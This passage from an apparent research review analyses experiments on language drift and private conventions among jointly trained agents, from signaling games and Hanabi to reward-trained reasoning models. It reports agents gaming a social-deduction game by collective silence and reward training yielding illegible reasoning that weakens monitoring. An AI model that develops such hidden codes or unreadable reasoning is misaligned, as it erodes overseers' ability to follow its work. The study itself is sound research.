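A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the two listeners differ in more than whether they learn. Lazaridou and colleagues describe pretraining on human captions only for the fixed listener, so its small advantage could come from the pretraining or from being fixed. Separating the two effects would require a third listener that starts as a copy of the fixed one and keeps learning with the speaker.

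The picture game results are too weak to support Stöpler and colleagues' claim that a fixed listener "largely prevents semantic drift". However, a speaker's success with the fixed listener did predict its success with people, so the fixed listener is a sensible source of reward when no person is available, whether or not freezing it prevents drift.

### When every message is a human caption

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether a pair could develop private meanings when the speaker could not write bad English. The scoring speaker could choose only from captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. The joint listener learned throughout, and the researchers varied how many other parts of the two agents the reward could change.

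Both agents processed the pictures with a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network pretrained on other pictures. In the most restricted version, both ResNets stayed frozen and the speaker learned only how to choose captions.

| Parts that learned, besides the rest of the listener | Partner's success | Human success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
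| The above and the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| The above and the listener's image network | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The more the agents could change, the better they understood each other and the worse people understood the speaker. The "Mike has a hat" message comes from this test.

A speaker can send a private code through its choice among true captions because the game requires little information. Picking one of two pictures takes at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats, while choosing among five captions can convey up to $\ln 5\approx1.61$ nats, whatever the captions mean.

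Some of the partner's improvement may come from better vision rather than language drift. An image network that keeps learning on these pictures should get better at telling them apart, which would help the listener succeed more often even with ordinary English. Human success is therefore the more informative measure, and it fell by only 0.04, a little under twice the sampling error if there were 400 judgments per row. An apparently identical speaker scored 0.93 with people elsewhere in the paper, compared with 0.92 here, so the human figures are fairly repeatable.

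This is still the paper's best evidence for co-adaptation as Lazaridou and colleagues describe it, because the design rules out bad grammar and false statements. But it doesn't isolate the listener's part. The listener was learning in all three versions, and adding its image network lowered human success by 0.02, the same as adding the speaker's. A version with a completely frozen listener would have shown whether the speaker could lower human success by itself.

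### Language models that stopped talking

The experiments so far used small networks, mostly recurrent ones. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies larger language models trained together on a game in which crewmates have to identify an imposter among them. The players discuss their suspicions and then vote on whom to eject. Each crewmate is both a speaker and a listener.

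When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes settled on staying silent during the discussion. Only the imposter spoke, and everyone voted against whoever had spoken. This won the game without the reasoning the discussion was supposed to encourage. The researchers fixed this by freezing one crewmate so that it would not follow the others when they changed strategy.

The silence is a good example of a convention that needs co-adaptation. A crewmate gains nothing by keeping quiet while its teammates are still talking, and voting against the speaker works only if every crewmate has gone quiet. A frozen crewmate that keeps talking makes this rule unreliable, because the players would sometimes eject one of their own side. In this respect, it has the same effect as a wider community that doesn't know the private agreement.

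The crewmates' silence is a change in how they used conversation, not in what any word meant. The paper describes it among several failures the researchers met while developing their method and reports only that it happened "sometimes". This shows that the effect can occur in language models but gives little idea of how common it is.

Besides freezing one crewmate, the training included another safeguard, a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities, much like the one for the fine-tuned speaker in the picture game. When the penalty was too small, all the reward-trained models began to output random tokens after a few rounds of training, and their performance stopped improving. A successful private code should have raised their performance, so this looks more like damage to the models' language than like players adapting to each other.

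## Experiments that give a trained agent a new partner

Cross-play pairs each trained agent with a partner it did not train with. Unlike freezing an agent, this does not change how the original pair learns. If a pair's success depends on conventions that only its two members share, both should do worse with a new partner. The human listeners in the picture game were also new partners, but most cross-play experiments use other networks, which can play thousands of rounds.

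### What a score with a stranger can show

The usual procedure is to train $S$ pairs separately by the same method, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sampled rounds. The experimenter then plays the speaker of each pair $i$ with the listener of each pair $j$ and records the score $X_{ij}$. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compare the average score of agents with their own partners (self-play) to their average score with the others:

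$$\text{gap}=\frac1S\sum_i X_{ii}-\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}X_{ij}$$

In the two-button game, an English pair and a reversed-code pair would score 0 if they exchanged partners. With $n$ equally likely states and $n$ words, two pairs that settled on signaling systems at random would use the same word for one state on average, so their cross-play score would average $1/n$.

An agent can also score low with a stranger for reasons unrelated to a private code. The stranger may be bad at the game. To avoid counting incompetence as miscoordination, Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of their 22 versions of a training program because the agents scored too low even with their own partners. An agent may also have learned to leave most of the work to its training partner, which fails with a partner who does the same. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents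 via Strategic Risk Aversion*, found that standard joint training consistently produced this kind of free-riding. *Compositional RL* (2026) reports that training a language model on its own reward can improve the model while making it a worse collaborator, even though it had no training partner to develop a code with.

One rough check is to compare the mixed pair with both original pairs. If the original pairs differ only in skill, the mixed pair should usually score between them. A score below both suggests that the two agents' habits are incompatible.

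A high cross-play score can also mislead, because two training runs may depart from English in the same direction. Their agents will then understand each other even though people can't understand them. To detect this, the experimenter needs a partner that still uses words as people do.

### The strategy game

Jacob and colleagues trained agents to play MiniRTS, a strategy game in which each side gathers resources, builds units and tries to destroy the other's base. Pairs of people had played 5,392 games, one writing commands and the other carrying them out, which produced 76,045 examples of a command and the actions that followed. The researchers first trained two models to imitate these players. The instructor chose from 500 commands, and the executor chose an action for every unit on the board.

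The agents then trained by reinforcement against a fixed set of scripted opponents, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. In ordinary joint training, one instructor and one executor learned together on the original rules. In multitask training, one executor learned with three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units do well against which. The imitation instructor, which had learned only from the human games, then served as the new partner.

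| Instructor | Executor | Games won | Games won after three times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 30.3% | – |
| Joint | Joint | 65.7% | 86.9% |
| Multitask | Multitask | 76.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitation | Joint | 48.4% | 59.2% |
| Imitation | Multitask | 60.7% | 67.2% |

The jointly trained executor's win rate was 17.3 points lower with the imitation instructor than with its own. Jacob and colleagues take the multitask executor's higher win rate with the imitation instructor, 60.7% against 48.4%, as evidence that it drifted less. But the multitask executor also won more with its own instructor, and its win rate fell almost as much when it changed partners, by 15.8 points. Each win rate comes from 2,000 games, so sampling error alone could explain the 1.5-point difference between the two drops. With three times the training, the drops were 27.7 points for the jointly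 trained executor and 23.4 for the multitask one, which is somewhat better evidence that multitask training helps the executor work with unfamiliar instructors.

The loss from changing partners doesn't establish that the jointly trained pair had a private code. The imitation instructor had learned only the strategy people showed it, so it probably gave worse orders as well as using the words differently. A difference in skill would also put the mixed pair's 48.4% between the imitation pair's 30.3% and the joint pair's 65.7%. The imitation instructor did much better with the jointly trained executor than with the imitation executor, so the jointly trained executor must still have understood many of the commands in roughly their ordinary sense. A better control would be an instructor that had learned strategy by reward while its executor stayed frozen at the human meanings.

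Jacob and colleagues came closer to this control by using instructors trained with reinforcement learning under other rules. Under three rule sets on which neither executor had trained, the joint executor won 74.8%, 57.5% and 73.2% of games with these instructors, and the multitask executor won 88.3%, 72.9% and 87.3%. The multitask executor was clearly acting on the commands, because it won only 33.2% of games under the first rule set when given random commands. These results favor multitask training more strongly, but the win rates still reflect both how well an executor understands commands and how well it fights.

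### When "swordman" came to mean "spearman"

A more direct measure is whether the executor builds the unit named in the command. Jacob and colleagues sampled commands from a random instructor and kept those that named a unit to build, such as "build swordman" (the game's spelling), and that the executor responded to by building some unit. For each unit named, they calculated how often the executor built each kind of unit. They then added up the probabilities of all the mismatches, which would total 0 for a perfectly obedient executor. The total was 2.98 for the joint executor and 1.98 for the multitask one.

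If the sum covers all six units in the game (peasants and five kinds of fighter), the joint executor built the wrong unit about half the time, and the multitask executor about a third of the time. Drift may not explain all of these errors. A random command may suit the state of the game badly, and the imitation executor may already have built the wrong unit fairly often. Jacob and colleagues give no figure for the imitation executor, so the data support the claim that the two methods differ, but we can't estimate how far either one drifted.

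Some words changed more than others. Jacob and colleagues single out "swordman", which the joint executor tended to read as "spearman". They suggest this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game. An executor that built spearmen by mistake would win slightly more often, and the reward would reinforce the mistake. They did not test this explanation.

If they are right, the change differs from the swap of "red" and "blue" through an unused word, because here the new reading brought more reward than the old one. This would also explain why a pair that already knows English drifts at all, which the two-button model does not. Both agents may understand "build swordman", but if the instructor orders swordsmen when spearmen would be better, the pair can get more reward when the listener disobeys.

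The pair can collect this gain in two ways. The instructor can start ordering spearmen, which leaves the language intact, or the executor can build spearmen when told to build swordsmen. A small model, which is not in Jacob and colleagues' paper, shows what happens when both agents learn. Let $\sigma$ be the share of orders in which the instructor asks for a swordsman, $v$ the probability that the executor then builds one, and $\delta$ the advantage of having a spearman instead. The executor always reads "spearman" correctly. The pair loses $\delta\sigma v$ compared with the best possible play, so gradient ascent gives

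$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=-\delta v\qquad\qquad\frac{dv}{dt}=-\delta\sigma$$

The instructor's use of "swordman" ($\sigma$) and the executor's ordinary reading of it ($v$) both decline, while $v^2-\sigma^2$ stays constant. Suppose the executor starts out fully obedient, with $v=1$. If the instructor initially asks for swordsmen half the time, $v$ falls to $\sqrt{1-0.25}\approx0.87$ by the time the instructor stops asking for them, and the executor still usually reads the word correctly. If the instructor initially asks for them 90% of the time, $v$ falls to $\sqrt{1-0.81}\approx0.44$, and the executor then misreads the word more often than not.

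If the executor is frozen, the instructor learns to ask for spearmen and the words keep their meanings. If the instructor is frozen instead, it keeps asking for swordsmen, and the executor learns to build spearmen every time. The drift is complete even though only one agent is learning, so co-adaptation isn't necessary for it. In this model, joint learning reduces the drift because the instructor also corrects its orders.

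The real game is more complicated, since swordsmen do extra damage to spearmen and are sometimes the right choice. A change of rules can also remove the incentive. Under one of the other rule sets used in multitask training, swordsmen can hurt dragons and spearmen can't. An executor that built spearmen in place of swordsmen would be at a disadvantage there, so the shared executor had a reason to keep the meanings of the two words distinct. Jacob and colleagues' theorem about a shared listener with opposed tasks depends on a similar conflict between rewards.

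### Neutral and reward-driven drift

Unlike neutral drift, reward-driven drift moves a pair to a usage that earns more reward than its previous one. *ConventionPlay* (2026), which identifies conventions from cross-play scores, allows for both. It gives English and French as an example of two conventions agents might follow, and adds that some conventions can earn much more reward than others.

The two kinds of drift should look different in an experiment:

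- Neutral drift should take separate training runs in different directions, so agents from different runs should misunderstand each other. Reward-driven drift should take most runs the same way, so these agents may cooperate well and still misread a person.
- Reward-driven drift should slow down once the pair has collected the gain, whereas neutral drift can continue.
- If a designer changed the rules to make swordsmen the stronger unit, reward-driven drift should reverse, with "spearman" coming to mean "swordman". Neutral drift would have no reason to change direction.

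Jacob and colleagues trained joint pairs under three other rule sets. They report which units the executors built under the original rules but not under the other three, so their results don't settle the last point.

Even a small honesty cost $\varepsilon$ counteracts neutral drift, but it counteracts reward-driven drift only if it exceeds the reward gained by drifting. Supervised training on human text at a given weight may therefore stop neutral drift but not reward-driven drift.

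### Private conventions in Hanabi

The clearest evidence that separate runs settle on incompatible conventions comes from agents that play Hanabi and never learned a human language. Hanabi is a cooperative card game where players see their partners' cards but not their own. They score up to 25 points by playing cards of five colors in the right order. A player can spend a turn on a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one color or one rank. The rules fix the literal content of a hint, but players often also use it to suggest a move.

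Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The starting point was the existing Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) method, in which an agent learns by playing with itself. Each agent then played 10,000 games with every other agent trained with the same method.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the other agents |
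|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD and both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All these agents played very well with their own partners, so weak play can't explain the drop from 23.97 to 2.52. Hu and colleagues also found that one agent hinted a certain color to tell its partner to discard the first card, while the other agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

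The five colors are interchangeable, like the words in a signaling game, so each run had to settle on its own way of assigning moves to colors. Other-play prevents this by shuffling the colors separately for each player during training. An agent can't rely on "red" meaning a particular move if its partner may see red as blue. The extra task of predicting whether each card was playable also helped, because it encouraged the agents to stick to the literal information in hints.

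The gap between agents' scores with themselves and with new partners varies a good deal with the setup. The 12 agents had four different network designs. Hu and colleagues report that an earlier self-trained agent, picked for its good cross-play, scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed. Wolski and colleagues used other-play in a different cooperative game to test whether small differences in the training code create further misunderstandings. They found hardly any difference between agents from the same version, which averaged 4.89 with each other, and agents from different versions, which averaged 4.85.

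But playing well with agents from other training runs doesn't reliably predict playing well with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with the earlier agent and one with their best other-play agent. The earlier agent had scored 20.99 points with agents from other runs but averaged 9.15 with people. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people and did better in 15 of the 20 paired comparisons, with two ties. A three-player experiment in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) had a similar pattern. Agents trained with other-play scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs and 12.18 with a bot that imitates human players. Part of the drop with people and the bot must come from their weaker play, but the results are also consistent with separate runs sharing habits that people don't have.

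Other-play would not fix language drift. If a designer shuffled all the words in a signaling game separately for the speaker and the listener, no word could carry information and the pair would do no better than guessing. Hu and colleagues assume that the agents share no meaningful labels, but in a language people already speak, shared labels make cooperation with strangers possible.

### Overcooked, and a control for weak partners

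Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied a game with no messages. Two cooks share a kitchen and have to serve as many soups as possible, each made by putting three onions in a pot and waiting for them to cook. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents that learned together. They also trained two networks to imitate recorded human players. One served as a training partner, and the other, trained on separate recordings, took the place of a human in the tests.

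The self-trained agents scored very well with themselves and much worse with the stand-in for a human. To find out how much of this loss came from the stand-in being a poor cook, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with it. That agent's score is roughly what a good partner could achieve with this cook. It was lower than the self-trained agents' score with themselves, so the stand-in's poor cooking caused part of the loss. But it was well above the self-trained agents' score with the stand-in, and that difference comes from the self-trained agents' own habits. The strategy-game experiment had no such control.

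Some of these habits were arbitrary. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-trained agents usually relied on everyone walking in the same direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise, and they kept bumping into people who went the other way until the person changed direction. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the human filled the bottom one. The choice of direction is neutral, like the choice between two equally good words.

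Carroll and colleagues considered whether self-trained agents merely fail in unfamiliar situations, in which case training with any erratic partner would fix the problem. They thought this unlikely, because agents trained in a population had the same problem, and so did a planning program that can handle any situation. In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with the human imitator again did better than both kinds of self-trained agent, but by less than in simulation. The researchers suspect that people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the simulated human partner could not do. A test with real people may therefore understate how far an agent has departed from human convention.

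Self-play does not always lead to private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five separate training runs did about as well with one another as with partners from their own run. Driving may leave less room for private conventions than Hanabi does, since the lanes already determine much of what a driver should do.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

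Language models learn many shared conventions from human text, so one would expect them to cooperate with new partners more easily. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models on Hanabi without training them together. The best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, far below the 24 that specialized agents reach with their own partners. But when two different models played together, their score fell between the scores each got with a copy of itself. Differences in skill alone would produce this result, whereas the SAD agents of Hu and colleagues scored far below that range with new partners.

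An agent can share conventions with a new partner and still fail to coordinate with it. *NestRL* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a cooking game with partners that adapt to it. When every partner could cook every recipe, the agent did better than several specialized agents because it could choose a recipe and the partner would follow. Its success rate fell to 33% when the partners differed in what they could cook and it had to work out their abilities. This failure showed no sign of a private code.

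Conversation alone does not seem to lead these models to develop private codes. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded in a referential game without forming conceptual pacts as people do. People shortened their descriptions by the second mention of an object, while the agents shortened theirs only a little. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) likewise found that none of the unmodified models it tested formed conventions as a game went on. After further training to form them, the models used much shorter messages and were nearly as accurate as before. Models can therefore learn this ability through training, and the reward in joint training could encourage it.

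There is less evidence about language models that learn together. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains one model to write the harness (the instructions and tools around a task) and another to do the task with it. Its results suggest that a mismatched harness can make the second model perform worse and may also spoil what it learns from the attempt. But a mismatched harness may just be a bad one, so this doesn't show that the two models developed private meanings. Qu and colleagues included a small preliminary experiment on jointly trained language models, which again concerned free-riding.

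Many factors affect task scores, so it may be better to test the words directly. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose giving two agents the same events and asking each whether a term applies. Their method accepts the term only if a statistical upper bound on the rate of contradictions between the agents' answers is low enough. With a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, this requires at least 52 comparisons without a contradiction. In a content moderation task with fine-tuned language models, restricting the agents to accepted terms cut their disagreements by 51%.

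This test could miss drift entirely if the speaker and listener trained together, because two agents that both used "swordman" for spearmen would never contradict each other. The speaker or the listener has to be a person, or a model that still uses the words as people do.

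## Drift when only one model is trained

A frozen listener can misjudge a speaker's English even if it learned from human captions and so uses words roughly as people do. In *Calibrate your listeners!*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) found that speakers learned to steer such a listener with strings of unrelated words, which other listeners trained on the same kind of captions could not understand. Co-adaptation can't be the cause, because the frozen listener never learned anything from the speakers.

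### Exploiting a frozen listener

In the game, the speaker sees three images of computer-drawn shapes and sends up to ten tokens, and the listener has to pick the target image. Wang and colleagues first trained listeners on 15,000 games with generated captions such as "blue circle", then froze them. The speaker's loss was $-\ln$ of the probability the listener assigned to the target, and its gradient passed back through the message to the speaker.

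The agents had only the 15 tokens that the captions use in one version, and the roughly 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early large language model, in the other. Wang and colleagues then tested each speaker with its own listener and with listeners it had not trained with. The figures are averages over ten runs on new games, where guessing would score 33%.

| Vocabulary | Success with its own listener | Success with other listeners | Share of its tokens that occur in captions |
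|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, one speaker's message for a red shape was "suppressed suppressed Mix".

This isn't strictly drift, because Wang and colleagues describe no pretraining of the speaker on captions. The result shows that a frozen listener alone doesn't teach the speaker English, but the same weakness would exist if the speaker started with good English.

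Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to the listener's poor calibration. A well-calibrated listener would give each image a probability of about ⅓ when it receives a string unlike anything in its training, but theirs gave one image nearly all the probability. This is probably because the captions used only a handful of tokens, so training never updated the listener's representations of the other 50,000, which stayed at their random starting values. Each listener therefore had an arbitrary but fixed reading of "suppressed". With so many untrained tokens, some string will make the listener pick red shapes, and the gradient leads the speaker to that string. Another listener has different random values, so it can only guess. A frozen listener's penalty on unconventional words therefore protects English only where the listener's readings came from English.

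Their remedy was to train the speaker against the average of 30 listeners, each trained on different games from a different random start. Suppose a nonsense string leads one listener to give the target a probability of 0.99, while the other 29 give it ⅓ on average. The ensemble's average probability for the target is then 0.355, for a loss of 1.04. A caption that all 30 understand with probability 0.9 has a loss of only 0.105, so training now favors the caption. With 30 listeners, the share of the speaker's tokens that occur in captions rose from 1% to 48%, and its success with new listeners came close to its success with the ones it trained on. The language was still poor, and the speaker described one red shape as "rect rect rect rect".

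The direct measurements of overconfidence are weaker evidence than the ensemble result. They used nonsense strings from a speaker trained against a single listener, so training had already selected the strings for making a listener confident. If the same listener was used in the test, high confidence was guaranteed. The ensemble result avoids this problem because it comes from changing the listener and observing the effect on the speaker.

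### A frozen listener with little drift

Singh, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Know your audience*, also froze the listeners and reported very little drift. Their speaker described an image to two listeners and earned a reward when the first found it among three distractors and the second didn't. Both listeners were copies of the same pretrained network, which scores how well a text matches an image, but the researchers altered what the second one saw. When the second listener saw only grayscale images, the speaker had to learn to mention color.

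On colored pictures of clothing, the share of the speaker's captions with a color word rose from 56% to 100%, while the share that correctly named the garment fell from 44% to 0%. On ordinary photographs, the share with a color word rose from 3% to 99%, and captions such as "person in front of a bicycle" were replaced by ones such as "red and white". The speaker's captions changed greatly in content, but the words kept their conventional meanings, and a separate language model assigned the captions about the same probability as before.

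The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Wang and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker at the start | No training on captions | Pretrained captioner |
| Parts of the speaker that learn | The whole network | A small adapter between a frozen image network and a frozen language model |
| How the reward reaches the speaker | Gradient through the listener | REINFORCE |
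| What the listener learned from | Captions with a few different words | Large-scale image and text data |
| Test with unfamiliar listeners | Yes | No |

The frozen language model probably did the most to prevent nonsense. The adapter can only change the language model's input, and a model that writes English for almost any input is unlikely to write "suppressed suppressed Mix". REINFORCE also helps because it can only reinforce sentences that the speaker writes, whereas a gradient through the listener can raise the probability of a word the speaker has hardly ever used. The second listener gave no added protection because it had the same weights as the first and would have shared its quirks.

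The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about concluding that there was little drift. Singh and colleagues checked the captions with word lists and a language model, and they noticed some degradation in some runs. In two cases, color words lost some of their meaning although no listener had changed. When the reward was the difference between the two listeners' match scores, rather than a correct choice among images, the speaker trained against the gray listener tended to give every image the same color. A speaker trained on the clothing pictures, then tested on photographs, used "red" in nearly twice as many captions as a speaker trained on photographs, including for some images that weren't red. The researchers suspect that the average of the eight training colors was slightly reddish.

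### Forgetting

Reward training might also damage a model's English even when there is no listener to exploit. A language model stores its knowledge of grammar and word meaning in the same parameters that reward training adjusts, so an update that improves the score could overwrite some of that knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This would explain text that gets worse, such as the random tokens from the social deduction players, but not a changed word that the partner decodes correctly, since the speaker's forgetting wouldn't teach the partner what the word now means.

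The best direct evidence suggests that reinforcement learning causes relatively little forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Some copies learned from worked examples, and others from a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers then tested the models on unrelated abilities such as common-sense reasoning and programming. At equal performance on the new task, the reward-trained models kept their old abilities almost intact, whereas the models trained on worked examples lost much more.

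Shenfeld and colleagues reproduced the result in a small experiment that resembles a signaling game with synonyms. A network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a 4. Supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels made the network forget an unrelated task, recognizing clothes, faster than reward training did. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original behavior made it forget least. Forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task. A simple curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models.

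The update rule shows why reward training stays close to home. Take a speaker with one softmax score per word, and two words $a$ and $b$ that a frozen listener always understands. Following the average gradient,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=(\pi_a-\pi_b)(1-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the speaker's average reward. If it uses "child" 90% of the time, "punk" 1% of the time and misleading words otherwise, then $\bar r=0.91$ and the right-hand side is 0.08, so "child" pulls further ahead of "punk". Words that work equally well get reinforced in proportion to how often the speaker already uses them.

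This advantage doesn't extend to the listener in a jointly trained pair, which learns by supervision from whatever the speaker writes. The English of Lee and colleagues' speaker also drifted, even though the speaker was trained by reinforcement. Their translators were much smaller than Shenfeld and colleagues' model, and their listener was learning too, so it's unclear which difference was responsible. Benchmark scores for common sense or programming also don't show whether a model still writes as people do. Forgetting probably contributes to drift when updates are large or nothing keeps the speaker close to its original word probabilities, but the evidence doesn't support it as the general cause.

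### Reward for the final answer

The same issue now arises in language models that reason before they answer. Developers train many of them with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek reported that one of its models, trained this way, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

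Sullivan and Koller define the drift of such a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a problem, $z$ the reasoning, $y$ the answer, and $P$ the distribution of what people would write. Nobody can compute $P$, but the proofs only need it to exist. The measure is large if the model gives a very low probability to text that people often write, and infinite if it gives zero to anything a person might write.

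Sullivan and Koller first prove that reward training allows this quantity to grow without limit. For each problem, they take the reasoning that people are least likely to write and follow it with the best answer. Mixing more and more of this behavior into the original model never lowers the reward, but it drives the probability of ordinary reasoning to zero. This is the analogue of relabeling the words in a signaling game, and like that example, it shows only what the reward permits. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, and cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding as a reason to expect little drift on tasks the model can almost do already.

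The second theorem gives a finite bound for supervised training, where the examples contain reasoning as well as answers. A short argument gives the same conclusion as their longer proof. The supervised loss is the average of $-\ln\pi$ over the examples, and no term in it can be negative. If training never raises the loss above its starting value $L_0$, an example that makes up a share $q$ of the data can contribute at most $L_0$, so

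$$\pi(z,y\mid x)\;\ge\;e^{-L_0/q}$$

With $q=\frac12$ and $L_0=2$, the model must give that solution a probability of at least 0.018. But with $q=0.001$ the minimum is only $e^{-2000}$, which gives no protection in practice. Supervised training prevents infinite drift, but the theorem does not establish how much finite drift can occur. The theorem also defines safety relative to the supervised examples, so a model that learns from unnatural text will end up writing unnatural text.

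### Does natural language cost reward?

Sullivan and Koller prove in their third theorem that a designer can always make a higher reward possible by allowing somewhat more drift, however much is already allowed. They conclude that developers can't keep a model's reasoning readable without giving up performance.

The proof depends on the fact that the drift measure includes the answers. A KL divergence over reasoning and answers splits into two parts:

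$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, and that this holds whatever reasoning they write. Now take a model that reasons exactly as people do, word for word, but makes fewer mistakes in the final answer. The first part of the measure is then zero, and the second part gives:

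| Model's error rate | Reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.60 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999999 | 1.06 |

As the model's errors vanish, its drift grows without limit, even though its reasoning has not changed. People sometimes write wrong answers, so under this definition a model that never does has drifted infinitely far from them. If the measure counted only the reasoning, the theorem would be false, because this model would have no drift and could still get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward.

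Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in the theorem may come entirely from the answers. They respond with the example of a task that people mostly fail. A model that kept to human reasoning on such a task would write mistaken arguments followed by correct answers, so its reasoning could no longer mean what it appears to mean. That is a fair point about models that imitate typical human attempts, but a model could also write a new and correct argument in plain English. The measure would count that argument as drift too, because few people would have written it, even though anyone with the right training could follow it. Reasoning that people are unlikely to write can still be legible, and only illegibility makes reasoning hard to monitor.

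Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether readable reasoning lowers reward in practice, and Sullivan and Koller have not run one for this theorem. The reports they and others cite give mixed evidence. DeepSeek found that a penalty for mixing languages improved readability but lowered performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a case where rewarding only accuracy made small models completely stop keeping to the intended language, and adding a reward for language consistency fixed this without reducing accuracy.

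### Reasoning that other models find harder to follow

Sullivan and Koller compared reward training with supervised training on grade-school word problems. They used three small models previously trained only to predict text (Llama and Gemma with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen with 1.5 billion) and ran each method five times per model.

To measure legibility, they cut off the trained model's reasoning at 10% intervals from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other language models then guessed the trained model's final answer without seeing the problem. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. The table gives the area under the curve of differences in agreement, reward-trained minus supervised, so a negative number means the reward-trained reasoning was harder to follow. In the second row, the readers are models from the other four training runs of the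 same kind.

| Readers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Other runs of the same kind | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

Comparing versions with similar accuracy did not change any of the signs. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between models to how much new behavior each had to learn. Before training, Qwen could already solve 61% of the problems, but it often failed to stop and kept inventing further questions, so its last answer was the wrong one. It reached 79% in large part by learning to stop. Llama went from about 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, which required them to learn something new. They think that learning new behavior also changes how a model writes when nothing in the reward constrains the text.

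The published examples show the change. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The reward-trained Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the correct answer, 23. Another problem is about the price of grooming a dog, and the model wrote that the dog itself cost $100. These may be a weak model's mistakes that happened not to affect the answer. They also resemble "punk", because the text is wrong but the part of the model that reads it still recovers the right result.

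The comparison is between reasoning from reward-trained models and text from models trained to copy human solutions. It doesn't include what the same model wrote before training, so it doesn't show that reward training made the reasoning less legible. The readers may also be familiar with the compact style of the human solutions. With only three models, the comparison can't separate novelty from whatever else distinguishes Qwen.

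The second row is a kind of cross-play. It suggests that the reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma went in different directions, as expected under neutral drift. But there is no self-play score to compare it with, which would show how well each run follows its own truncated reasoning. The reward-trained readers were also worse at arithmetic than the supervised ones, which would make them worse at finishing any model's calculation.

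Studies of larger models give some support. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 models to weaker models, which had to finish the problems. Reasoning by the more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39, and the length of the text didn't explain this. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and also the most helpful. A strong model's reasoning may also help less because it skips steps that a weaker model needs, even if it is written in ordinary English. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reward training in general, and reports that supervised training beforehand makes it easier for another reader to get from the reasoning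 to the answer.

### One model as speaker and listener

Only one model learns in these experiments, but it has two jobs. It writes the reasoning, then reads it in order to produce the answer. For a sampled piece of reasoning $z$ and answer $y$ with reward $r$, the REINFORCE update follows

$$(r-b)\,\big[\nabla\ln\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

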